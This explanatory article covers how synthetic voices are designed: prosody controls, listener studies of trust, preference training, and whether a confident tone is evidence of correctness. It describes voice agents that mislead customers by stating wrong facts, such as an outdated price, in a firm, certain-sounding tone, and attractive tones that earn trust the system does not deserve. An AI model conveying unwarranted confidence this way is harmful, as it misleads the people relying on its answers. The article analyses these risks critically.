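# Designing AI voices to be trusted: how prosody influences listeners, and when that is manipulation

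## What prosody is and how a synthetic voice gets it

Prosody is the pitch, intonation, rhythm, pace, pauses, loudness and emphasis of speech, as distinct from the words. Listeners use it to tell a question from a statement and to form impressions of the speaker, such as how confident, kind or honest they sound. These cues have become design choices in text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns written text into spoken audio, and in voice agents, which are AI systems that talk with people on a device or by telephone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT by voice or dictation each week.

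A company that controls how a voice speaks can make instructions easier to follow. It can also try to make the voice sound more trustworthy than the system behind it is. Experiments can test how well this works, and philosophers, designers and lawmakers disagree about when it is acceptable. Knowing what a designer can change helps with both questions.

### The features of speech

| Feature | What it is |
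|---|---|
| Pitch level | How high or low the voice sits on average |
| Pitch range | The distance between its highest and lowest points |
| Intonation | The rise and fall of pitch over a phrase |
| Pace (speech rate) | Words, syllables or speech sounds per unit of time |
| Pauses | Silences, with their length and position |
| Loudness | The strength of the sound, in decibels |
| Emphasis | The extra prominence of one word over its neighbours |
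| Articulation | How fully and distinctly the speaker forms each sound |
| Jitter | Small differences in duration between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next |
| Shimmer | Small differences in strength between one vibration and the next |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | The regular, repeating part of the sound compared with the noise in it, in decibels |

Jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio are measures of voice quality. A hoarse voice typically has a lot of jitter and shimmer, and a breathy one has a low harmonics-to-noise ratio because air noise mixes with the tone. Designers usually ask for a "breathy" or "gravelly" voice and listen to the result rather than setting these values directly.

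Pitch needs a little more explanation. Physically it corresponds to the fundamental frequency, F0, which is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz (vibrations per second). A synthetic voice has no vocal folds but imitates the result. Human hearing works roughly by ratios here, so researchers often measure changes of pitch in semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano. If a voice moves from frequency f1 to frequency f2, the distance is

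semitones = 12 × log2(f2 / f1)

A doubling of frequency is 12 semitones, or one octave. A rise from 100 Hz to 112 Hz is 12 × log2(1.12), or about 2 semitones, while a 12 Hz rise from 200 Hz is only about 1 semitone. An experimenter who wants to raise a deep voice and a high voice by the same audible amount therefore has to use semitones, because equal steps in hertz would change the deep voice more.

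Kochanski and colleagues (2005) found that English speakers mark important syllables mainly by making them louder and longer, whereas textbooks had given the main role to pitch (F0). Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) cite this finding in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, along with research that puts the best speed for remembering spoken information at around 180 words per minute.

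### One renewal notice, three deliveries

Suppose a telephone agent has to read this to a customer: "Your subscription renews on Friday at twelve dollars a month unless you cancel before then." The sentence has fifteen words and takes five seconds to say at 180 words per minute.

An urgent version of the notice is 30 percent faster and takes a little under four seconds. It has no pauses, a pitch a few semitones higher, heavy stress on "Friday" and "cancel", and a steep fall at the end. It sounds as if the customer is about to miss a deadline. A reassuring version is 20 percent slower, with a pause after "month", a low and fairly level pitch, and a gentle fall on "then". It sounds as if everything is in order and the customer has nothing to do. An unsure version has a hesitation before "twelve dollars" and a rise in pitch at the end, as many yes-or-no questions do. The customer may start to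 wonder whether the agent has the right price.

The date, the price and the right to cancel are the same in every reading. But "cancel" stands out in the urgent one and is easy to miss in the reassuring one, so the delivery affects both the mood and which facts a customer is likely to act on.

These are tendencies of English, and the listener's background matters. Many speakers in Australia and New Zealand end ordinary statements on a rise without feeling any doubt. In its instructions for one sample New Zealand voice, OpenAI specifically rules out "repeated rising endings". Researchers also disagree about simpler cues. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Apple, Streeter and Krauss for the claim that people hear fast speakers as more empathic, while a 2026 paper on politeness cites the same study in a passage that links empathy with slow speech. Designers have reason to be suspicious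 of any table that assigns one emotion to each acoustic setting.

### From recorded fragments to predicted pitch

Older commercial voices were mostly concatenative. An actor recorded many hours of speech, and software cut the recordings into fragments, often shorter than a syllable. To produce a new sentence, the software found fragments that fitted the text and joined smoothly, then strung them together. The prosody came from the recordings, so if the actor had read everything neutrally, the voice sounded neutral. Changing the pitch or length of the fragments too much made them sound distorted, so adding a convincingly reassuring tone, for a renewal notice for example, could require another day of recording.

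Neural voices generate the sound with a neural network instead. In one common design, the process runs like this:

1. Software converts the text into phonemes, the individual speech sounds.
2. A network that has learned from recordings predicts a duration, a pitch and a loudness for each phoneme.
3. A further network turns these predictions into a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment.
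4. A last component, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audible sound.

Step 2 is the useful part for a designer because duration and pitch are plain numbers there, and anyone with access to the system can change them before it produces any audio. Leschanowsky and colleagues describe several research systems that create emphasis this way, and report a 2023 finding by Joly and colleagues that lengthening the phonemes of a single word can be enough to make it sound stressed. Many newer systems have no explicit step 2 and produce compressed audio directly from text. This often sounds better but leaves fewer numbers to adjust, which is one reason companies have moved towards written instructions.

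The customer first picks a voice, which already has its own prosodic habits. Google labels its 30 featured voices by the impression they give, such as "Firm", "Warm", "Friendly" and "Knowledgeable". Customers can also order a custom voice. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* page advertises voices built from a written description, with adjustable accent, age, pitch and texture, and the company compares its models with competitors' by blind listener preference. OpenAI lets approved customers copy a consenting speaker's voice from a recording of 30 seconds or less. OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide warns that the copy includes the speaker's cadence, energy, pauses and habits, so a recording of a salesperson will produce a voice that talks like a salesperson.

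### Markup

Markup gives the most literal control, because the developer puts tags around a piece of text to specify how it should be spoken. The standard is the World Wide Web Consortium's Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), and Microsoft's *Customize voice and sound with SSML* describes how a large commercial service uses it. A developer can set pitch, pitch range, rate and volume. Microsoft asks customers to keep pitch between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original (an octave down to about 7 semitones up) and rate between half and double speed. Pitch changes can be given in hertz, percentages or semitones. The choice of unit matters because equal percentage changes up and down are unequal in semitones. By the formula above, the preset "high" (plus 20 percent) raises the voice by about 3 semitones, while "low" (minus 20 percent) lowers it by nearly 4.

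Developers control intonation with a separate setting, the contour, which lists points in the sentence and a pitch change for each. For example, the pitch might go up 20 Hz at the start, down 2 semitones 10 percent of the way through and up 10 Hz at 40 percent. To give the reassuring renewal notice its final fall, the developer would add one more point and pitch change at the end of the list. Microsoft warns that contours do not work on single words or short phrases.

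Some of its voices also accept named styles. "Gentle" is mild and polite, with lower pitch and less vocal energy; "fearful" has higher pitch, more energy and a faster rate; and "serious" is strict and commanding, with a firm cadence. Other styles are for customer service, empathy and upbeat advertising. Developers set a style's intensity with a number from 0.01 to 2, where 2 doubles the normal strength.

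Even so, a voice may not follow the markup's numeric values exactly. Microsoft treats them as suggestions and limits or replaces those that a voice cannot produce. Some of its voices, including the high-definition neural ones, do not support all the tags, so the customer may have to choose between a better voice and a more controllable one.

### Instructions in plain language

By late 2026, developers usually directed a commercial voice by describing the delivery in ordinary words. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* guide, for its Gemini 3.8 speech models, separates the script from a style field, where a developer might write "speaking slowly" or "monotone and flat". Other controls go into the script itself. Capital letters stress a word, dots and dashes create hesitation, and tags insert a short or long pause, a breath, a sigh or a laugh at an exact point. Google also recommends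 writing in the "oh" and "uh" of spontaneous talk to make the speech sound natural.

OpenAI's text-to-speech model takes similar instructions on accent, emotional range, intonation, speed, tone and whispering. The *Acting Instructions Guide* from Hume AI, an expressive-speech company, covers emotional tone, style of delivery, rate and a setting for the silence after an utterance. Research systems offer more control over voice quality. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), for example, accepts free-text requests for a breathy, hoarse, tense or relaxed voice, and users can combine several in one instruction.

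Most commercial products turn a phrase like "calm and reassuring" into pitch and timing inside the network, where the translation is hard to read. *BatonVoice* (2025) makes this step visible by having a language model write out the prosody, much as a developer does by hand in SSML. The model receives the text and the style instruction and produces a list of segments, each about a second long or more, with numbers for average pitch, pitch slope, energy, energy slope and spectral centroid, a measure of how bright the sound is. Pace follows from the number of words in a segment, and the boundaries between segments suggest where pauses might go. A speech generator then works from this list.

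Models learn to follow such instructions from examples, many of which developers create artificially. For *UltraVoice* (2025), a training dataset for spoken dialogue, a language model rewrote ordinary questions to include a request about delivery, such as for a sad tone or a slow pace, and used synonyms to vary the wording.

It is easy to check whether a system follows instructions about simple features of speech. *FlexiVoice* (2026) asked for fast, normal and slow speech and for a high, normal and low voice, then measured phonemes per second and median F0 and calculated how closely the measurements followed the order of the requests. *StyleBench* (2026) tests whether a conversational model can turn its emotion, speed, volume or pitch up or down over successive turns. The text of the answer stays the same, so any difference must come from the delivery.

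Finer control is still unreliable. *TASTE2* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than 100 features of delivery, which even the leading models did not consistently control. A developer who asks for a "slightly less enthusiastic" voice might hear the change in one sentence but not the next.

### Models that answer in speech

All the methods so far turn a finished text into speech, and early voice agents produced their speech the same way. The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a TTS model to read it out. Transcription removed much of the user's prosody, such as a trembling voice.

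Speech-to-speech models take in audio and produce audio directly. The first ones waited for the user to stop talking before replying. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. Many times per second it computes whether to talk, pause, keep listening or interrupt. It can even say "mhmm" while the user is talking, so designers now have to consider timing too. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-learning company Speak reports almost 80 percent fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier turn-based systems.

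The developer steers such a model mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* separates the prompt that describes how a voice sounds from the prompt that describes how it should behave, and illustrates the difference with a custom voice called Cleo. Cleo is a radio announcer who talks as fast as clarity allows under one behaviour prompt, but speaks at about half its usual speed under another, which asks for longer syllables rather than long silences. Other sample prompts tell an "encouraging coach" to make eight to twelve small listening sounds in half a minute, and a friend who hears a funny story to begin with "a little involuntary giggle". OpenAI's starter template for new agents asks for a calm, friendly voice that speaks warmly and without hurrying, so developers who don't change it get an agent that speaks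 roughly that way.

These instructions shape the speech as the model generates it. OpenAI's *Realtime 1.5 Prompting Guide*, for an older speech-to-speech model, notes that the speed setting only plays the audio faster, so a developer who wants the agent to sound brisk has to ask for brisk speech in the prompt. Prompting also has limits. OpenAI says that a GPT-Live agent may keep talking for a moment after an interruption, whatever its instructions.

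Not every company offers this much. xAI's *Speech to Speech API* guide, for the Grok voice agents, states that the prompt controls the agent's words but not the sound of its voice, and advises developers to leave out instructions about speaking rate or emotion. However, its own examples ask for "a calm, helpful tone". When the prompt can't change the delivery, the voice and the model determine it.

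### Politeness that nobody programmed

The same thing happens whenever a developer leaves the style open. Google recommends trying a script with an empty style field first, because most requests need no instruction. *TASTE2* points out that success at following style requests is little evidence of how well a model picks a delivery when the user hasn't asked for one. That choice depends on the model's training. A network that learns from human recordings can reproduce patterns in how people talk to customers, children or strangers, including patterns that no engineer knew about or wanted.

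*Do AI voices follow social nuances?* (Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested one such regularity, the finding that people speak more slowly when they are being polite. Japanese speakers slow down when they use honorific forms, for example, and Catalan speakers when they make a large request or address a stranger. One explanation is that slow speech signals that the speaker is not pressing the listener.

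The researchers had 11 voices from Google's AI Studio and 11 from OpenAI read the same 105-word script, an introduction to a getting-acquainted study. The prompts asked for either a "polite and formal" or a "casual and informal" reading and didn't mention speed. Each voice read the script ten times in each style, which made 440 recordings.

All 22 voices were slower on average under the polite prompt. The difference was statistically significant for every Google voice and for 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices. Based on the paper's syllable timings, polite readings lasted 14 to 48 percent longer with the Google voices and 2 to 11 percent longer with the OpenAI voices. Human speakers given the same instructions in an earlier experiment took about 6 percent longer.

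Rabin and colleagues suggest that the systems may apply the rule more strongly than people do. That fits Google's voices but is doubtful for OpenAI's. The paper compares systems and people using Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by the spread of the measurements, and ten readings by one synthetic voice vary less than readings by different people. OpenAI's voice Echo slowed down by about 7 percent, much as the human speakers did, but its d was 2.26 against 0.66 for the humans, mostly because its readings varied less.

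A second experiment tested whether listeners notice the difference. Each of 195 participants heard one polite and one casual recording by the same voice and sorted them by tone. Of those who heard a Google voice, 83 percent sorted the recordings correctly, compared with 68 percent for OpenAI's voices and the 50 percent expected from guessing. For three of the five OpenAI voices in this test, the result was not clearly better than chance. The researchers measured only pace, but participants heard complete recordings, so pitch or intonation may have helped them as much.

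The prompts also mix politeness with formality, so either could have caused the slowing. The training-data explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. Rabin and colleagues had no access to the companies' data, so they could not rule out that Google paid actors to read slowly under the label "formal". The study does establish that the person writing the prompt can change the pace of a voice without asking for a different pace.

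A company that writes "polite and formal" into the instructions for its renewal calls may therefore get a notice that is up to 50% longer, and may never find out. This is a problem for any account of manipulation that requires intention. The company could easily check by generating the notice ten times with the instruction and ten times without it, then comparing the lengths of the audio files.

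## Liking a voice and trusting it

Suppose the company that makes the renewal calls plays two versions of its notice to a group of customers, and most of them prefer the slower one. The company still doesn't know whether they thought the voice was human, whether they believed it, or whether they would have been right to believe it.

Liking a voice means finding it pleasant or attractive and being willing to hear more of it. Finding it natural means hearing it as close to a real human voice. Perceived trustworthiness is an impression of the speaker's character. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, in *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (2025), describe it as the traits, such as honesty, warmth and competence, that influence whether a listener will rely on someone. A listening test can measure these three impressions, but not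 whether trust is warranted, which depends on how reliable and well-meaning the system is. To find out whether customers should trust the renewal agent, somebody has to compare its prices with the billing records and ask whose interests it serves.

Impressions also differ from behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people check the answers of AI chatbots, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. It cites reviews that warn against treating people's dependence on a system as a sign that the system deserves it. In *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, Torre argues that ratings don't predict trusting behaviour. Torre measured behaviour with a money game instead. Most of the experiments in this section collected only ratings.

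### Scores and averages

The usual measure of a synthetic voice is the mean opinion score. Listeners rate a recording, typically from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the developer averages the ratings. In the comparative version, listeners hear two recordings and rate how much better one is than the other. A 2024 paper on NaturalSpeech, a neural system, reported no significant difference between the system's output and human recordings on either measure.

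An average rating doesn't show how much listeners disagreed. A score of 3.5 could come from listeners who all gave 3 or 4, or from half giving 5 and half giving 2. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri make this criticism in *Attractive synthetic voices* (2025). They add that published tests often leave out the instructions given to listeners, so a reader can't tell whether they were judging quality or naturalness.

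Their own experiment shows that average ratings can hide how much listeners disagree. They played 75 Americans the sentence "Kids are talking by the door", spoken by four actors and four neural voices, each in four emotional styles. Listeners rated from 1 to 7 how attractive each voice was and how much they would like to interact with the person. When they heard the same recordings again, they largely agreed with their own earlier ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.71 for attractiveness and 0.77 for willingness to interact. Agreement between different listeners was only 0.18 and 0.21. Because people's tastes differ this much, a developer who picks the voice with the highest average rating may be picking one that many customers dislike.

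The experiment also distinguished how human a voice sounded from how much people liked it. Bruder and colleagues' participants rated the synthetic voices lower than the human ones, at 3.45 against 4.28 for attractiveness and 3.49 against 4.10 for willingness to interact. Yet when the same people later sorted the recordings, they labelled 45 percent of the synthetic ones as human. The synthetic voices dated from December 2022, so the gap in ratings may well be smaller now. Voices that sounded happy got higher ratings than those that sounded sad or angry, in both human and synthetic speech.

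### Training a voice on listeners' choices

Developers can also use listeners' judgments to change the model. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, did this with a Korean voice trained on 18 hours of one woman's side of conversations with customers. They first tried an automatic reward, which was higher when speech-recognition software transcribed the output correctly and when the model assigned its own output a high probability. The share of wrongly transcribed characters fell from 2.9 to 2.2 percent, but because the reward did not measure prosody, the pitch flattened until the voice was close to monotone.

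They then turned to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of examples. One round works like this:

1. The current model produces several readings of each text.
2. People listen to two readings of the same text and choose one. Shin and colleagues collected 200 such pairs per round.
3. Training makes the chosen reading more probable relative to the rejected one.
4. The updated model starts the next round, with new readings and new choices.

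The objective in step 3 needs a little notation. The model builds speech out of a long string of sound tokens, so it assigns a probability p(y | x) to any reading y of a text x. Call the chosen reading y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻, and let p_ref be the probabilities from the model as it stood at the start of the round. Then

gap = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

gap_ref = log p_ref(y⁺ | x) − log p_ref(y⁻ | x)

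loss = −log σ(β × (gap − gap_ref))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. At the start the two gaps are equal, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training widens the gap by 10, the loss drops to 0.31. If the gap moves by 10 in the wrong direction, the loss rises to 1.31.

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of analysing contests. In this model, each reading has a hidden score r, and a listener prefers reading a to reading b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). A developer could train a separate model to estimate these scores, then train the voice to score highly without straying too far from where it began. DPO skips the separate model. If the second step is solved optimally, a reading's score equals β × log(p / p_ref) plus a constant that depends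 only on the text. Both readings are of the same text, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving the loss above.

The setting β controls how far the voice may drift. With β at 0.01, the gap between the preferred and rejected readings has to widen by 100 to lower the loss as much as a widening of 10 does with β at 0.1. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared these two values in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, using human recordings as the preferred readings and the model's own output as the rejected ones. On one test set, the share of wrong words in transcripts of the voice rose from 3.9 percent before this training to 4.6 percent with β at 0.1 and 29.8 percent with β at 0.01. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can also fall when the preferred reading becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.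 After DPO, Vu and colleagues' model gave every human recording they checked a lower probability than before.

Shin and colleagues had more success, though less than their abstract suggests. In a blind test, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had the more natural pitch and flow, and the researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by d points is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. The model from the second round of DPO scored highest, with 1190 points. By this formula, it would win about 92 percent of comparisons with the monotone model (754) and about 79 percent with a commercial ElevenLabs voice (955).

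But the original model already had 1150 points, and a 40-point lead means winning only about 56 percent of comparisons. The models from the first and third rounds scored lower than the original. The 596 votes average about 17 for each pair of the nine rated systems, and the paper gives no margins of error. The experiment is good evidence that training on transcription alone ruins prosody, but weak evidence that training on listeners' choices improved the original voice.

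In other work, "preference" may not refer to listeners. *JoyVoice* (2025), a system for conversations between several synthetic speakers, counts a reading as preferred if its transcript has no wrong characters and rejects it otherwise. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), on separating one speaker's voice from other sound, ranks candidates with a program that predicts opinion scores. A company that advertises a "preference-trained" voice might mean any of these.

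None of these methods rewards accuracy, because both readings in a pair have the same words. If the renewal notice gives the wrong price, both readings do too, and the listener judges only how they sound.

### What makes a voice sound trustworthy

Developers could run the same procedure with a different question, such as which reading sounds more honest. Several experiments suggest what they would get.

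Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues at the University of Essex had 180 people in Britain rate six human and six commercial synthetic speakers from 1 to 7 on the statement "This speaker sounds trustworthy". Each speaker read three neutral seven-syllable sentences. The humans read them once in their ordinary voice and once trying to sound trustworthy, with no advice on how to do it. Their ratings were about one point higher when they tried to sound trustworthy.

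The researchers then estimated how each acoustic feature related to the ratings, with the other features held constant. In practical units, their main results are:

| Change in the voice | Change in the rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Sentence half a second shorter | +0.3 |
| Average pitch 50 Hz higher | about +1 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio 5 dB higher | −0.75 |
| Jitter one percentage point higher | −0.17 |
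| Shimmer one percentage point higher | −0.08 |

The amount of pitch variation made no significant difference.

This table is not reliable enough to use as a recipe. The estimates come from only 12 speakers, and the analysis allowed for differences between listeners but not between speakers, so the results look more certain than they are. Some of them also conflict. Listeners gave higher ratings to voices with less jitter and shimmer, which are smoother, but lower ratings to voices with a higher harmonics-to-noise ratio, which are cleaner. The women in this small group had both higher pitch and cleaner voices than the men, which makes it hard to tell the effects apart.

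The comparison of humans with machines has a similar weakness. Synthetic voices scored higher than humans speaking normally, by about half a point for White speakers and by one point or more for South Asian and Black speakers. But each ethnic group had only one man and one woman. The Black man took 2.7 seconds on average to say seven syllables in his ordinary voice, while the White speakers and the synthetic voices took around 1.5. By the estimates in the table, his pace alone would lower his score by about 0.7 points. The abstract reports that synthetic voices scored lower than humans who were trying to sound trustworthy, but that difference was not significant in the overall test (p = 0.35), and only the White speakers scored clearly higher than the synthetic voices.

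*Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which 580 people heard an assistant speak with high or low intonation and at a high or low rate. More intonation made people feel more attracted to the assistant, in the one-sided way that people can like a radio presenter, but only when it spoke fast. People who felt more attracted also reported more trust, partly because the assistant seemed more human to them. Adding intonation to a slow, reassuring voice might therefore not make people like or trust it more.

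In *Building Trust Through Voice*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. The assistant read positive reviews in a positive or neutral tone and negative reviews in a negative or neutral one. Listeners found the positive and neutral voices more attractive than the negative ones, and those who found a voice more attractive also rated the assistant as more trustworthy. The researchers had expected a positive tone to do better than a neutral one, but found no significant difference. Some listeners took a flat delivery as a sign of objectivity. Although the assistant was reading out customers' opinions, one listener said the neutral version "was giving more factual statements, rather than opinions".

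Both experiments suggest that tone affects how attractive a voice seems, and that attraction in turn affects trust, but the evidence for the second effect is weaker. The researchers controlled the tone but only measured attraction, using a questionnaire. People who already trusted the assistant may have liked its voice more for that reason, or a good mood could have raised both ratings. Pias and colleagues warn that designers could use an attractive tone to gain trust that the assistant doesn't deserve.

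Listeners don't always trust a more realistic voice more. Do, McMahan and Wisniewski (2022), in *A New Uncanny Valley?*, had an animated woman argue for compulsory final-year university exams in an older, concatenative synthetic voice, a neural version of the same voice, or a recorded human voice. The 79 listeners found her less trustworthy with the neural voice than with the human one, but only the men clearly rated her lower with the concatenative voice. The researchers suggest an "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human.

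These results don't show that listeners trusted the older voice more than the neural one. Each voice was compared with human speech, and a significant difference in one comparison but not the other doesn't establish a difference between the two synthetic voices. With six groups of about 13 people each, chance could easily decide which results reached significance. The paper is also inconsistent about the women, who distrusted the neural voice according to the abstract but showed no significant differences according to the introduction.

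*Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on trust in a robot and reliance on its advice. In the main study, 68 people played the game Battleship with advice from a robot that had either a natural or a mechanical voice. The natural voice had no direct effect on trust, but players who heard it were more likely to keep following the robot's advice after repeated bad advice.

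In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) tested how prosody makes a speaker sound certain or honest. They used software to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and duration of two-syllable nonsense words, such as "bazin" and "vizou", from moment to moment. In the first of four studies, 20 French speakers heard 880 pairs of these words and chose which version sounded more certain. In another session a week earlier or later, they chose which version sounded more like a lie. Both versions in a pair were the same word spoken by the same person, so listeners could judge only by the prosody. By averaging the chosen versions, the researchers could work out which patterns of pitch, loudness and duration listeners associated with certainty and with lying.

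Voices that sounded certain and voices that sounded honest had nearly the same prosody. Both had a falling pitch, a louder start, a faster pace, and less variation in pitch and pace. English and Spanish speakers later recognised the certain-sounding versions as well as French speakers did. Average pitch made no reliable difference. This finding and the Essex result for pitch can both be right, because the Essex result compares different people, including men with women, and "trustworthy" covers warmth as well as honesty.

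Designers still face an awkward choice, because lively intonation can make a voice more attractive, at least when the voice is fast, but listeners associate certainty with steady pitch. Preferences also depend on context. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite research in which people preferred slow, low-pitched voices in healthcare because they sounded calm and empathetic. So no single voice sounds trustworthy in every setting, although a company can look for the one that works best on its own customers.

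### Whether a confident tone is evidence

If people hear certainty and honesty in a voice, it matters whether they are right to. For synthetic voices, there is a simple argument that they are not:

1. A person's tone carries some evidence of how certain and how honest the person is.
2. A designer can set a synthetic voice's tone without regard to whether its answers are correct or honest.
3. A tone is evidence that an answer is correct only if the tone is more likely with a correct answer than with an incorrect one, and the same goes for honesty.
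4. Therefore a confident synthetic tone need not be evidence that the answer is correct or honest.

Only a modest version of the first premise is true. Goupil and colleagues studied what listeners hear, which doesn't by itself show that listeners are correct. For evidence about speakers, they rely on earlier research, which found that people's voices changed with their certainty and competence even when nobody was listening. The likely reason is that the effort of searching for an answer makes speech slower and less even, and disrupts the usual fall in pitch and loudness as a speaker runs out of breath. Goupil and colleagues compare these vocal changes to shivering, which is a reaction to cold that people can also fake.

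The evidence about honesty is much weaker. Lying may take effort too, but studies of liars' voices have given mixed results, and a practised liar can sound certain. Listeners seem to know this. In a later study, 17 of 20 people rated speakers as more certain in the versions with the falling, steady delivery. Another 20 people heard the same recordings but believed that the speakers were poker players who might be bluffing. They disagreed about who was lying. Eight suspected the hesitant speakers, seven suspected the confident ones, and five showed no clear pattern.

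The study's recordings are a good example for the second premise. "Vizou" is a made-up word, so nobody can be certain or uncertain of it, and software produced the confidence that listeners heard. Only 3 of the 115 participants across the four studies mentioned that the voices sounded artificial. Commercial developers can also make a voice sound confident through markup and prompts, and they can choose a calm voice before the agent receives any questions.

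To illustrate the third premise, suppose that a human speaker's answers are correct 70 percent of the time, and that the speaker sounds confident on 80 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, 56 are correct and sound confident, and 12 are incorrect and sound confident. A listener who hears confidence should therefore raise their estimate that the answer is correct from 70 to 82 percent. Now suppose that a synthetic voice with the same accuracy sounds confident every time. Its correct and incorrect answers sound alike, so the estimate should stay at 70 percent. A listener who judges this voice like the human one will overestimate the chance that an answer is correct by 12 percentage points.

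Human tone is often just as empty as a synthetic voice's. A call-centre worker who reads the renewal notice from a screen has no personal knowledge of the price, and the speakers in the Essex study gained a point simply by trying. The problem is therefore that tone can be separated from knowledge, in people as well as machines. But the worker may still hesitate when a customer asks something unexpected or the price looks wrong. A voice agent with a fixed style won't hesitate unless someone designs it to.

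A synthetic tone may also carry some evidence by accident. A speech-to-speech model learns from human conversation and could pick up the link between hesitation and doubt, much as commercial voices seem to have picked up the habit of speaking slowly to be polite. But to use that evidence, a customer would have to know how strong the link was in that particular system. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research on written answers, which found that language models were less accurate in English when they used expressions of certainty. If a voice followed the same pattern, a listener should believe a confident answer less than a hesitant one.

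### A wrong answer in a firm voice

Suppose a subscription has gone up to fifteen dollars a month, but the renewal agent is working from an old record. The customer asks, "Is it still twelve?" Without pausing, the agent answers, "Yes, it's twelve dollars a month," with a strong start and a steady fall in pitch.

A human worker who had heard something about a price change would probably have slowed down or let her voice rise, and the customer might have asked her to check. Here he hears all the usual signs that a speaker knows the answer. He interprets the voice correctly by the standards of human conversation, but he ends up with a false belief about the price and is a little more confident in it than he would have been after reading a text message.

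*The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) describes the same problem in spoken navigation, where an authoritative tone can imply that a route is certain and safe when the system has no good grounds for implying either. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), experimenters randomly gave written explanations hedged, neutral or confident wording, regardless of whether they contained an error. The paper cites earlier findings that confident wording increases trust even in wrong answers. Those findings concern wording, and the voice experiments above measured impressions of speakers. A firm voice probably also increases belief in a specific false answer, but neither kind of evidence shows by how much.

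### Tying the tone to measured confidence

The argument has a gap, because a designer who *can* set the tone independently of the answer doesn't have to. A system could estimate how likely its answer is to be correct and choose the delivery accordingly. The renewal agent would use a firm reading when the billing record was up to date. When the record was old, it would use the unsure reading, with a pause before "twelve dollars" and a rise at the end.

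If the estimates are good, this makes the tone evidence of whether an answer is correct. Suppose the agent gives 1,000 answers, 700 in a firm voice and 300 in an unsure one, and that 95 percent of the firm answers and 50 percent of the unsure ones are correct. Then 815 answers are correct, so a customer who ignores the tone should give any answer about an 82 percent chance of being correct. A customer who listens to the tone can give a firm answer a 95 percent chance and an unsure one 50 percent, and knows when to ask for written confirmation.

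*The Scenic Route to Deception* proposes something similar in words, using a set of hedges that get stronger as the system's confidence falls. *MetaFaith* (2025) develops prompts that ask language models to express their actual uncertainty. One of them permits fillers such as "uh" and "I guess" only where they match the model's confidence, and a TTS system would turn these into audible hesitation. Google, however, advises developers to write "oh" and "uh" into scripts so that the speech sounds natural. If an agent does both, a customer who hears "uh, twelve dollars" can't tell whether the agent is unsure of the price or the "uh" is there only to sound natural.

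An unsure tone might even work better than a standard disclaimer. In the last of the studies by Goupil and colleagues, people remembered nonsense words slightly better when they heard them in a doubtful or dishonest-sounding voice, although the task had nothing to do with trust. The researchers think that such a delivery attracts attention. If so, a hesitation just before the price would draw attention to what the customer should check. However, this small effect was measured over only a few seconds, and remembering a price better would not help customers if the price was wrong.

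The scheme needs well-calibrated confidence estimates, meaning that answers with an estimate of 80 percent are correct about 80 percent of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research from 2017 showing that neural networks were often poorly calibrated, with many errors among their high-confidence predictions. If only 80 percent of the firm answers in the example were correct, the firm voice would again mislead customers, despite the designer's good intentions. A company can check this by fact-checking several thousand answers and calculating the accuracy for each tone separately.

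Even an accurate signal of uncertainty may not help if it makes people doubt every answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people who saw a confidence score for each recommendation were more likely to accept the high-confidence ones. In another, hedged language made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. They trusted the system less overall instead of learning which answers to doubt. *The Scenic Route to Deception* also warns that constant hedging can tire users and make them doubt reliable answers. These results suggest using the unsure voice rarely and only for the specific item in doubt, though studies would need to test whether this works in speech.

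Commercial testing could easily undo the scheme. If a company asks listeners which reading they prefer, they may well choose the fluent reading over the hesitant one, because nobody has told them that the hesitation is accurate. Preference training would then make the hesitant reading less likely, and after a few rounds the voice might sound sure of everything. To prevent this, the company would have to compare only readings that sound equally confident, or tell listeners how likely the answer is to be correct and ask which reading best conveys that likelihood.

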